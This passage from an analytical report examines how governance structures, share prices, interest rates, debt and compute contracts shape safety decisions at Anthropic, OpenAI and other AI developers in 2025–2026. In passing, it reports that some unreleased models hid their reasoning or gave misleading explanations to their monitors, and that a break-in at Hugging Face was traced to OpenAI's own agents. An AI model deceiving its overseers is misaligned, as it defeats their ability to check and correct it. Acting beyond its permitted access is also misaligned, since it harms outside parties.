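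This is a better safeguard against investors than the old arrangement seemed to be, but a weaker one against the founders, because they manage the employees whose support they would need. Much depends on the majority required. If half the staff could approve a change, a popular chief executive might get it through in a week, but if 85% had to agree, a worried minority could block it.

The public has no direct way to hold the trustees to their purpose. Anthropic has said that it and certain large, long-term shareholders can enforce the trust agreement. A member of the public who thought the trustees had neglected safety would have to persuade Anthropic or one of those shareholders to act.

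### OpenAI's foundation

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, and OpenAI's non-profit foundation has more formal power over the operating company's board than Anthropic's Trust has over Anthropic's. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) therefore seems wrong to call Anthropic's public benefit status more important than OpenAI's foundation.

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019, it added a for-profit arm whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the non-profit, whose board controlled both. In October 2025, OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC, whose investors own ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if its value rose enough. Microsoft held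 about 27%. Later funding rounds have reduced these percentages, but the Foundation's control doesn't depend on its stake, because it can appoint every director of the company and remove them at any time.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to block the restructuring, since both supervise charities. The published conditions included these:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
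- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, and can stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings and see its information.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, had to be people who didn't sit on the company's board.
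- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The first condition is much stronger than the balancing duty. In the $10 billion example, OpenAI's directors couldn't reject the measure on the grounds that it would cost the owners $8.5 billion. They could still reject it if they thought the money would serve the mission better elsewhere. A developer that believes its mission depends on leading the field can justify a lot of capability spending that way. The conditions also don't guarantee safety researchers any share of the budget. Researchers could see a refused request for chips, like those from the Superalignment team, as a safety question, while management could see it as an ordinary allocation problem.

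Enforcement is also more realistic than at Anthropic. An attorney general can sue on the public's behalf if a charity neglects its purpose, without owning any shares. But the attorney general has to learn of the problem, understand it and be willing to sue one of the most valuable companies in the state.

The two boards had nearly identical members when the restructuring took effect, which is the bigger weakness. Directors who approved a risky plan at the company would have had to overrule themselves at the Foundation. Two separate directors help, mainly because they can ask questions and object, but they can't outvote the rest.

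### Founders at Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet

Founder control is common in technology. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. The founders' shares usually carry more votes than ordinary shares, often ten each. At ten votes per share, a founder with 10 of a company's 100 shares has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%. If the company sells another 100 ordinary shares, the founder's share of the vote falls to 34%.

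Mark Zuckerberg had roughly 61% of the votes at Meta in 2025 with about 13% of its shares. Outside shareholders have repeatedly tried to end the shares that carry ten votes each, and he has outvoted them. He spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality despite complaints from many investors. Elon Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes too. Neither company has an equivalent of Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's Foundation.

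Of the five, Alphabet is closest to ordinary corporate control. A hired chief executive, Sundar Pichai, runs it, and its directors answer to shareholders and have no special public purpose to serve. But its co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, which gave them a slim majority of the votes in 2025, enough to replace the board if they agreed.

| Developer | Who can choose the directors | Could the directors pay for a costly safety measure? |
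|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust chooses four and the founders three | Yes, after balancing it against other interests |
| OpenAI | The Foundation chooses all of them | Yes, and they must ignore the cost to shareholders |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Yes, if they think it serves shareholders in the long run |
| SpaceX | Musk | Same as Meta |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin together | Same as Meta |

At Meta and SpaceX, a founder can eventually lose control if the company sells too many new voting shares to pay for data centres. Anthropic's founders don't face this limit, but unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, they can't choose a majority of their board.

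### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The best-known test of these structures came on 17 November 2023, when the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The directors said he hadn't been consistently candid with them. They had no duty to increase profits for investors and were entitled to remove him.

Altman was back five days later. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes this to pressure from Microsoft, venture capital firms and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The directors could keep control only if they were willing to lose most of the staff OpenAI's value depended on. Of those who had voted to dismiss Altman, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

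The OpenAI board's attempt to remove its chief executive showed that a board's legal power to do this can have little effect if the staff and the main funder both side with him. It wasn't a clean test of safety against profit, though. A law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the board hadn't acted over product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors also explained their decision badly, which made it hard for employees to support them. A board that could show its staff evidence of a dangerous model might do better.

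At the time, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. Anthropic's Trust partly separates the people who choose directors from the people who make business decisions. But a board majority chosen by the Trust could still dismiss the chief executive, and the staff could threaten to leave.

### Investors' conditions and postponed listings

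OpenAI's investors have also used funding to change its structure. In October 2024, they invested $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for the money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank led a $40 billion round that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI was losing money and needed the full amount.

OpenAI's original restructuring plan, announced in December 2024, would have ended the non-profit's control. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general, and SoftBank went ahead with its investment anyway. The investors got the limit on their returns removed, while the Foundation kept its right to choose the board. This suggests the investors cared more about profits than control. They may also have concluded from the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023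 that a non-profit board was unlikely to defy them again.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to list its shares that year. The decision affects which outsiders have influence, though it isn't good evidence about who controls OpenAI, since companies delay listings for many reasons. WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026) argues that a public filing subjects an AI company to scrutiny that the existing patchwork of state privacy law and consumer protection doesn't provide. OpenAI has put off that scrutiny and still depends on a few large investors. Those investors can negotiate their own conditions, as they did in 2024 and 2025, while the millions of people who can buy Anthropic's Class A shares have to take the terms they're offered.

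On the day Anthropic went public, Dario Amodei said that the company wouldn't bend to business pressure. He doesn't have to worry that public shareholders will vote him out. But they can still sell their shares, which would reduce the value of his employees' pay. Customers can leave, and suppliers and lenders have contracts that don't depend on votes. In February 2026, nine months before the public could buy its shares, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause. It blamed competition, which the share structure doesn't protect it from.

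### The White House accord

The independent board committee that the White House accord calls for formally adds a check at companies where one person controls the votes, but its value depends on who can remove its members. At Meta, Zuckerberg could use the next board election to vote out directors who opposed him. Anthropic's safety and risk committee is better able to oppose the company's founders, provided the Trust supports it.

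The accord's outside auditor could be more useful, because directors and trustees otherwise rely heavily on what managers tell them. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, since the companies they inspect pay them. The law deals with this by making audits compulsory, requiring companies to publish the results and penalising auditors who do poor work. The accord has no such penalties. A listed company that falsely claimed to have followed the accord might face a lawsuit for misleading investors, but the lawsuit wouldn't require a better audit.

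### Protection from investors, and from everyone else

Supporters of founder control argue that it lets a developer give up revenue for safety without losing a shareholder vote or becoming a takeover target. The argument has some merit, because founders with a permanent majority don't need to buy out potential challengers, as some of the lawsuit winners did, and can keep $100 billion in reserve for a pause even if other shareholders demand a dividend.

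The same votes would protect founders who wanted to spend the $100 billion on a reckless training run. Investors are also sometimes more cautious than founders. Pension funds have a lot to lose from a catastrophe, and an insurer or a large customer may worry about lawsuits long before a founder does. Founder control therefore helps safety only as long as the founders are more cautious than the investors they have shut out. Anthropic's public shareholders are betting that the founders will remain more cautious for decades, or that it won't matter if they don't.

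The L.A. Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* argues that those shareholders could do nothing about bad management, and that nobody knows what would happen if the trustees decided the founders had lost their devotion to safety. The first point is slightly exaggerated, since shareholders can sell their stock or sue, though neither is likely to stop a training run. Founder control also doesn't remove every outside check at Anthropic, because the founders can't appoint or dismiss the four directors chosen by the Trust. Meta and SpaceX come closer to having no outside check, although courts and regulators still have some power over them.

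Anthropic's formal rules partly determine how a clash between the Trust and the founders would end. The Trust could install four directors who would dismiss Dario Amodei. The founders could block a merger or a change to the charter, but their 50.1% wouldn't let them remove those directors or reverse the dismissal. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders would then need employees' help to overrule the Trust.

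In 2023, OpenAI's popular chief executive and his staff defeated its board without any formal power to do so. At Anthropic, the founders and employees together seem to have a legal way to overrule the Trust. Many employees hold stock that could lose value in a long safety delay, though many also joined because they take the danger seriously. If they refused to back the founders, the Trust's decision would stand.

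## How investors price safety and danger

Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the Trust, but they can influence managers through the share price. Managers have a reason to avoid delays if investors pay less for a developer that delays a model, and a reason to be careful if investors pay less for one that takes risks.

### What a share price contains

A share entitles its owner to part of whatever cash the company eventually pays out. Investors estimate that cash and then discount it, because they would rather have money now and because the estimate may be wrong. If a company will produce cash of C next year, C grows at a rate g forever, and investors want a return of r, then

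value = C / (r − g)

In June 2026, the research firm PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need free cash flow of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030 to justify the $965 billion valuation investors had just given it. The calculation, published in *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), assumed a return of 12% and long-run growth of 3%.

The formula gives about the same answer. If free cash flow is $130 billion in 2030 and $134 billion in 2031, the company is worth $134 billion / 0.09, or about $1.49 trillion, at the end of 2030. Discounting that by 12% a year for four years gives roughly $950 billion. PitchBook expected 30% to 35% of revenue to become free cash flow, so Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. That is four to six times its annualised revenue in October 2026.

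All of the value in this example comes from cash that arrives after 2030, so news that changes investors' expectations for the 2030s can move the price more than this year's profit does.

### Dangers that a price can reflect

The calculation above assumes Anthropic survives. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance each year of ruining the company, through lawsuits or a government ban, while the rest of the economy carries on. The company's value falls from about $950 billion to about $810 billion. A safety programme that halved the yearly chance to 0.5% would add about $65 billion, so purely selfish shareholders should be willing to pay $10 billion for it. But they would first have to believe the programme worked, which is hard to check from outside the company.

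Smaller harms also affect the price. A fine reduces cash once, while losing a big customer reduces it for years. If a one-month pause cost Anthropic $10 billion of revenue over a year, as in the earlier estimate, the loss would be less than 1% of the value of its issued shares at the offering price, even if all that revenue were profit. A delay that let a competitor take customers permanently would cost far more.

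A catastrophe that destroys everything is different because it also destroys whatever else the investor could have bought. The table compares a developer's share with a government bond. Each pays $100 if nothing goes wrong, and each danger has a 5% chance. The example ignores interest and any extra return for taking risk.

| Danger | Share pays | Bond pays | Fair price of the share if the bond costs $100 |
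|---|---|---|---|
| An accident ruins the developer | $0 | $100 | $95 |
| A catastrophe destroys all wealth | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| An accident harms people who hold no shares and can't sue | $100 | $100 | $100 |

In the second row, the share pays the same as the bond whatever happens, so fear of the catastrophe gives investors no reason to swap one for the other.

Investors can't protect themselves from an AI catastrophe by choosing a careful developer, because if a reckless rival causes one, the careful developer's shareholders lose everything too. Even an investor who is terrified of AI might make more money from the reckless company, provided it grows faster in the futures where everyone survives.

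Most imaginable disasters are less extreme. After an engineered pandemic that killed millions, government bonds would probably still be worth something, and their owners would badly need the money. Investors who took this possibility seriously would pay less for shares that would collapse in such a pandemic. But the price would still reflect only their own losses, which could be a tiny part of the harm to society.

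### The warnings in the prospectus

Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that Anthropic's prospectus says AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The table suggests why investors could believe this and still buy the shares. The warning also gives analysts no probability or date to use in a forecast, and legal caution makes it hard to tell how seriously management takes each risk.

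Specific disclosures are more useful to investors. For example, Anthropic discloses that it depends on five large customers and warns that it may give up business for the sake of its public benefit.

Investors still ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). Real demand was probably lower, because investors in a popular offering often ask for more shares than they want, expecting to receive only a fraction of their order.

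### How investors priced Anthropic

Anthropic's value roughly doubled between May and early December 2026, with large swings along the way. The table uses Freedom Bunker's count of about 13.2 billion issued shares after the listing, not the fully diluted total of about 18.1 billion.

| Date | Price per share | Issued shares | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, private funding round | $58.90 | – | $965bn |
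| Early October, talk among investors | – | – | $2tn or more |
| November, first price range | $70–78 | $0.9–1.0tn | $1.3–1.4tn |
| 18 November, offering price | $83 | $1.1tn | $1.5tn |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $1.5tn | $2.0tn |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.3tn | $1.8tn |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.1tn | $1.5tn |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $1.6tn | $2.2tn |

Revenue growth can explain the whole rise in valuation from May to the listing. The total value rose by 55%, partly because of new shares, while the price per share rose by 41%. Annualised revenue rose by 72% over roughly the same period, from $47 billion in late May to $81 billion at the end of October. Investors therefore paid about 10% less for each dollar of revenue than they had in May.

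The $2 trillion figure is harder to interpret because nobody had bought shares at that price. Revenue kept growing in October, so falling sales can't explain why the offering came in lower. Investors had become more worried about AI in general. WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* mentions fears of an AI bubble, a possible regulatory crackdown by the next Congress, and the ousting of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Anthropic had also published its prospectus, which presented its accounts, voting rules and risk warnings together. The price doesn't show which of these factors investors reacted to.

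Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offering price on their first day and closed 17% above it. Major US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). On 24 November, the shares closed below $83 for the first time. The analysts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* blamed the fall on the size and price of the offering, doubts about AI spending, and competition from cheaper open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), but did not mention safety.

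The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* adds that some employees and insiders could sell part of their stock from the first day of trading. In *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, Moadel (2026) linked the slide to both the supply of shares and the prospectus's details on governance, but didn't measure how much each contributed.

The shares then rose for six sessions in a row to $121.04, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). That was 48% above the close on 24 November. Nasdaq announced only that evening that Anthropic would join the index, though some investors may have bought in anticipation. Funds that track the index will have to buy the shares regardless of Anthropic's safety record.

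Governance is a poor explanation for these swings, since Anthropic had the same voting structure at $82 as at $121. The structure could still have lowered the share price throughout. To measure that discount, researchers would need to compare Anthropic with a similar developer that has ordinary voting rights, and none has listed. Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* reports that investors are still working out how to value the company.

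### How analysts scored governance

PitchBook scored Anthropic out of 10 on five aspects of its business:

| Aspect | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% | 9.2 |
| Governance | 20% | 8.0 |
| Strength against competitors | 20% | 9.0 |
| Capital efficiency | 20% | 6.5 |
| Secure access to compute | 15% | 8.0 |

Anthropic's weighted average is 8.2, compared with 4.8 for OpenAI. PitchBook liked Anthropic's single-company structure, which it considered simpler than OpenAI's. But it expected the governance score to land between 5.5 and 8.5 once the prospectus appeared, the widest range of the five. It didn't yet know whether the founders would get special voting shares or whether the Trust would keep its role.

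A governance score of 5.5 would have lowered the average by only 0.5 points. Anthropic's valuation in May came to about $118 billion per point, so half a point would correspond to roughly $59 billion, or 6% of the company's value. This only gives a sense of scale, because PitchBook didn't estimate what investors pay for governance. It did estimate that Anthropic's fair value would be 70% to 81% lower if the company kept less than 35% of its revenue after the direct costs of its service.

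The score is also a poor measure of safety. PitchBook was assessing legal clarity and shareholders' rights, and a trust that could stop a dangerous training run might lower a company's score. The score predates the public prospectus, so it doesn't assess the final structure.

### What an event study can identify

Researchers often measure how investors react to news with an event study. They estimate how a share would normally have moved, given what the whole market did, and subtract that from how it actually moved:

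abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a share falls by 6% on a day when it would normally have fallen by 2%, its abnormal return is −4%. Researchers usually add up these returns over several days and average them across many events.

An event study measures only surprises. If investors already expect a strong new model, its release may not move the share price, even if the model is worth billions to the company. A share can also fall after good news if investors expected better. The method identifies the event's effect only if nothing else important happened at the same time.

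Small effects of safety announcements on share prices are hard to detect. Suppose a developer's shares typically move by 5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, and announcing a safety delay lowers them by 1%. The noise in the average over n announcements is about 5%/√n, so researchers would need around 100 announcements before the effect was twice as large as the noise, and frontier developers have made only a handful.

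### Share returns around model releases

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of global use. They built a weekly index from the growth in use, spending and customers, then sorted listed companies into five groups by how closely their shares had followed the index over the previous 13 weeks.

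Across 29 releases from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the most exposed group of companies beat the least exposed group by 1.7% from the day of release to five trading days later. Adjusting for other known influences on returns shrinks the gap to 0.9%, which is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. The reaction to 36 releases from other developers was smaller.

The companies in the study mostly aren't AI developers. The large company with the highest exposure was AppLovin, which helps makers of mobile apps advertise and earn money. The chip designer AMD was among those with the most negative exposure. The result suggests that investors expected frontier models to help some kinds of business more than others, but it doesn't show that a developer's own shares rise when it releases a model sooner.

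The gap between the most and least exposed companies also began to open before the releases. Investors may have heard about the models early, or developers may have tended to release them when the exposed companies' shares were already rising. In weeks without a frontier release, the most exposed companies still beat the least exposed by 0.34%, so releases account for only part of the gap.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

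*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares changes in asset prices around the releases of two Chinese models that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (pieces of text) that R1 produced, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model. Moonshot AI charged $15 for Kimi K3, which was much closer to its rivals' prices.

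| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |

The overall declines were almost identical, but different companies suffered. Taboga thinks investors read R1 as a sign that AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed, which hurt Nvidia. Kimi K3 didn't make AI much cheaper, but it gave customers another supplier. The companies it hurt most were Chinese developers that sold similar models and had no other large business.

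Zhipu lost about a third of its value in two days after Kimi K3 overtook its model as the highest-scoring open-weight model. A board considering a long pause could easily see this as a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have been much less exposed, though their figures come from thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges.

These are raw price changes, and Taboga doesn't claim that the models caused them. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also selling chip shares more widely, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Differences between companies are more informative than the size of any single fall, because news about the war is unlikely to have hurt Zhipu's shares so much more than Alibaba's, which fell only 0.7%.

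### Hacks, pauses and warnings in 2026

Safety incidents are harder to study than releases. OpenAI has no listed shares, and Anthropic had none during the hacks and training pauses from July to September 2026. Both companies have investors with listed shares, but most of those investors' value comes from other businesses. If a stake in a developer makes up 5% of an investor's value, a 10% fall in the developer's value should lower the investor's share price by only 0.5%.

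It is also hard to say when investors learned of an incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on 16 July, the day Moonshot released Kimi K3. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

Funding rounds give a rough indication of how investors price safety. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in the round that raised $122 billion earlier in 2026, and at $1.25 trillion in November, after the break-in, the pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. They clearly didn't think the incidents had ruined the company. But OpenAI had hoped for a higher valuation and twice as much money. Investors may have held back because of the incidents or because technology shares were falling, and the valuation doesn't show which.

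One prominent safety story has appeared since Anthropic's listing. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that more than two dozen sources thought AI's power was growing dangerously faster than people's ability to control it. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that some of the models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to the people monitoring them. Anthropic's shares fell by 6.5% that day, while the Nasdaq composite fell by 1.5%.

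If Anthropic's shares normally moved in line with the index, the abnormal return was −5%, or almost $60 billion. But Anthropic had traded for only three days before then, so nobody knew how its shares normally moved. They had also fallen the day before, while the Nasdaq 100 rose by more than 5%, so the abnormal return was at least as bad on a day without the report.

Even if the report did cause the fall, the reason would be unclear. Investors may have feared an accident or new laws. They may also have feared that caution would reduce revenue, because an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) supported the second explanation, warning that a model held back for safety earns nothing, but offered no measurements. Managers could delay a model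 to reassure investors who fear accidents or new laws, or release it to reassure those who fear lost revenue.

### Interest rates as evidence of beliefs

Share prices reveal little about a catastrophe that would destroy all wealth, but interest rates might reveal more. People who expect to be much richer in 30 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If many people saved less, borrowers would have to offer higher interest. In a standard economic model, the long-term interest rate after inflation is roughly

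r = ρ + h + γg

where ρ is how impatient people are, h is the yearly chance that everyone dies, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money matters less as people get richer.

With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no danger, the rate is 3%. If people expected AI to raise growth to 7%, the rate would be 8%. It would also be 8% if they expected growth to stay at 2% but saw a 5% chance of extinction every year. A high rate could therefore reflect expectations of rapid growth or a high risk of extinction, but a low rate would suggest that most investors expect neither.

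*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. The falls totaled about 1.5 percentage points, at a time when yields averaged around 4.25%. Taken literally, this means each new model made investors expect less growth or less danger. That would be odd, because forecasters at the time were starting to expect human-level AI sooner.

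Almost all the models in that study were closed, meaning their developers kept the weights private. Björkegren added more open-weight models, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and 2025. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Across all releases, the effect was close to zero.

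Investors might think that open models spread the gains from AI more widely, or that more companies will borrow to use them. Developers may also have happened to release open and closed models under different bond market conditions. If yields mainly reflected beliefs about transformative AI, stronger models should have moved them more, but Björkegren found no clear link between yield movements and either a model's performance or changes in forecasts of when general AI will arrive.

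Interest rates may also understate investors' fear of extinction. An investor who thinks rates are too low can bet that they will rise, but will profit only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the money. People who expect a catastrophe may therefore not bother to bet, in which case their beliefs won't affect rates. Developers' borrowing can also push up rates, even if nobody expects extinction or extraordinary growth. In late 2026, WFTV attributed higher borrowing costs partly to fears of inflation and partly to the AI industry's need for cash.

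### Whether investors reward capability over caution

There is too little evidence to show that investors penalise caution in itself. Anthropic held the largest IPO on record after disclosing that it had delayed a model and that an independent trust could choose most of its board. Investors may have thought such caution would protect the company from a ruinous accident, or they may equally have assumed it would never cost them much.

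Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Sam Altman has said OpenAI postponed its listing to deal with safety concerns. If that was the main reason, he may have expected them to be harder to deal with at a listed company. But investors were also losing enthusiasm for AI, which would have been a good reason to wait anyway.

There is better evidence that investors pay for growth, and more capable models are a developer's main way to grow. A pause of a few weeks would hardly change the cash that investors expect in the 2030s, but a pause of a year or two could, especially if rivals kept going. At $121.04, Anthropic's shares cost about twice as much as in May. On PitchBook's assumptions, the company would now need to produce about $250 billion of free cash flow in 2030 to justify the price, more than three times its annualised revenue in October.

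## What lenders and compute contracts require

Shareholders who expect huge profits in the 2030s may forgive a bad year in 2027. Lenders have less reason to be patient because they don't share in those profits. Someone who lends a developer $100 for a year at 9% gets back at most $109, however profitable its next model is. If the developer goes bankrupt, the lender might recover $40. Lenders therefore care mostly about how likely the developer is to repay them and how much they can recover if it doesn't.

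Lenders can influence a firm through conditions in the loan agreement, known as covenants, though they don't elect its directors. A covenant might limit further borrowing or require a minimum cash balance, and a borrower that breaks it may have to repay early. Lenders can also ask for collateral, which is property they can take and sell if payments stop. A firm that plans to repay an old loan with a new one has to satisfy lenders again when the old loan falls due, so lenders can influence it even if it has never missed a payment.

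### Bonds, chip leases and data-centre companies

A corporate bond is a loan to a company, divided into pieces that investors can trade. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, which roughly doubled its debt, according to Mint's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street*. Meta's whole business backs these bonds, so it can repay bondholders from its advertising revenue even if its AI earns nothing.

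A developer without a business like that usually has to offer lenders something they can seize. Investors often set up a separate company that borrows money, buys chips and leases them to the developer, whose rent repays the loan. In 2025, xAI planned to raise up to $12.5 billion in debt this way, along with $7.5 billion in equity, as Quartz's *Elon Musk’s xAI to raise $20 billion using special Nvidia-backed structure* reported. Nvidia was expected to invest about $2 billion of the equity, and the new company would buy Nvidia's chips.

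A separate company can also own a whole data centre. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up such a company for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, and Blue Owl paid about $3 billion for an 80% stake. The company borrowed another $27 billion by selling bonds at 6.58% interest, when Meta's own comparable bonds yielded 5.5%. The higher rate adds about $290 million a year in interest. In return, the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet, and Meta can leave its lease every four years.

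If Meta left and selling the site didn't raise enough to repay the bondholders and Blue Owl, Meta would still have to cover the difference. A lender quoted in *How Tech's biggest companies are offloading the risks of the AI boom* (Weise and Tan, 2025) described Meta as "renting risk". That seems right, although the guarantee leaves Meta with a good part of the risk.

### Does debt make managers careful?

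Jensen thought debt could stop managers from wasting spare cash. Managers can cancel a dividend, but they can lose the company if they miss an interest payment, so the cash goes to lenders before they can spend it on bad projects. He favoured having the firm borrow money and give it to shareholders, which leaves managers less to spend from the start. AI firms are borrowing to buy chips instead. Their debt pays for more capability work now and restrains them only when the payments fall due. Managers may then have to cut anything that doesn't bring in cash soon, including a lot of safety research.

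*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) describes an opposite incentive. Suppose a firm owes 100 and can choose between two plans. The safe plan pays 110, and the risky plan pays either 180 or 20 with equal probability.

| | Firm receives | Lenders get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| Risky plan succeeds | 180 | 100 | 80 |
| Risky plan fails | 20 | 20 | 0 |
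| Risky plan, on average | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The risky plan is worth 10 less in total, but the owners prefer it because it gives them an average of 40 instead of 10. Lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. This is called risk shifting, and whether owners prefer the risky plan depends on how much the firm owes. If the debt is D, between 20 and 110, the safe plan leaves the owners 110 − D. The risky plan leaves them 180 − D half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 90 − D/2. The owners are indifferent at D = 40 and prefer the risky plan above that.

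Lenders can anticipate this. If they expect the gamble, they'll lend only 60 today for a promise of 100 (ignoring interest), so the owners get 60 from the loan and 40 from the gamble. If the owners could convince lenders that the firm would choose the safe plan, they would get 100 from the loan and keep 10. That would leave them 10 better off, so before borrowing they have a good reason to accept covenants that rule out the gamble. But a covenant has to describe what it forbids. A lender can check a cash balance, but few lenders could judge whether a developer has tested a model enough.

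Debt can also discourage precautions. Suppose the firm has chosen the risky plan, and a safety measure costing 5 would raise the bad outcome from 20 to 60. After paying for it, the firm would receive 175 or 55, an average of 115, which is better than either original plan. The owners would still refuse, because their average would fall from 40 to 37.5. Lenders would gain 17.5 on average, so they could offer to reduce the debt if the firm took the precaution. A few private lenders could realistically arrange this, but it would be much harder for thousands of bondholders.

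Releasing a poorly tested model fits the example fairly well, since it could bring in a lot of revenue or ruin the firm. But financial risk isn't the same as danger to the public, and a long pause can also be a financial gamble if competitors might take the market. The incentive to gamble is weak while owners have a lot to lose. Anthropic's largest debt-like obligation, its rent on Broadcom-related chips, comes to about $161 billion, or 15% of the value of its issued shares at the offering price. In the example, the owners switch to the risky plan only when the debt exceeds 36% of what the safe plan pays. A developer whose value had collapsed while its bills stayed the same could easily be past that point.

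### Compute contracts that work like debt

Anthropic's commitment to Amazon works much like a loan. If Anthropic had used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would still have to pay the other $30 billion. Unlike a bank, which hands over money first, a cloud company has to supply the capacity. As the table shows, Anthropic's main way out of most of these contracts is a serious failure by the supplier. The table uses the terms that Tom's Hardware compiled, with the higher Google figure from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

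| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom-related leases | About $161.2bn | Five years per lease | Only after a default |
| Google | About $121bn | July 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | April 2036 | If Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
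| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | May 2033 | After a serious unfixed breach, or for capacity that never arrives |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | 2033 | After missed delivery or availability targets, or a serious unfixed breach |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | 2034 | After missed delivery milestones or a serious unfixed breach; either side can end $34.9bn of it if Lambda doesn't get its site in time |

None of these conditions lets Anthropic leave the Google or Amazon contract on the grounds that it has paused development. The SpaceX deal is the big exception, because Anthropic can end it by giving notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that if Anthropic gave notice on the days the initial periods end, in January and March 2027, the contracts would finish around the end of April and June. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic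 would pay SpaceX less than $19 billion in 2027 and nothing after that.

The clause that lets Anthropic cut its costs also lets SpaceX, a competitor, take back the chips on the same terms. In the original deal, which Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's May filing, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month. Its dependence on this capacity, which it could lose in three months, has since more than doubled. In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts claimed that the contract would end by mid-2027. Elon Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Infobae knew of no cancellation notice by 17 November.

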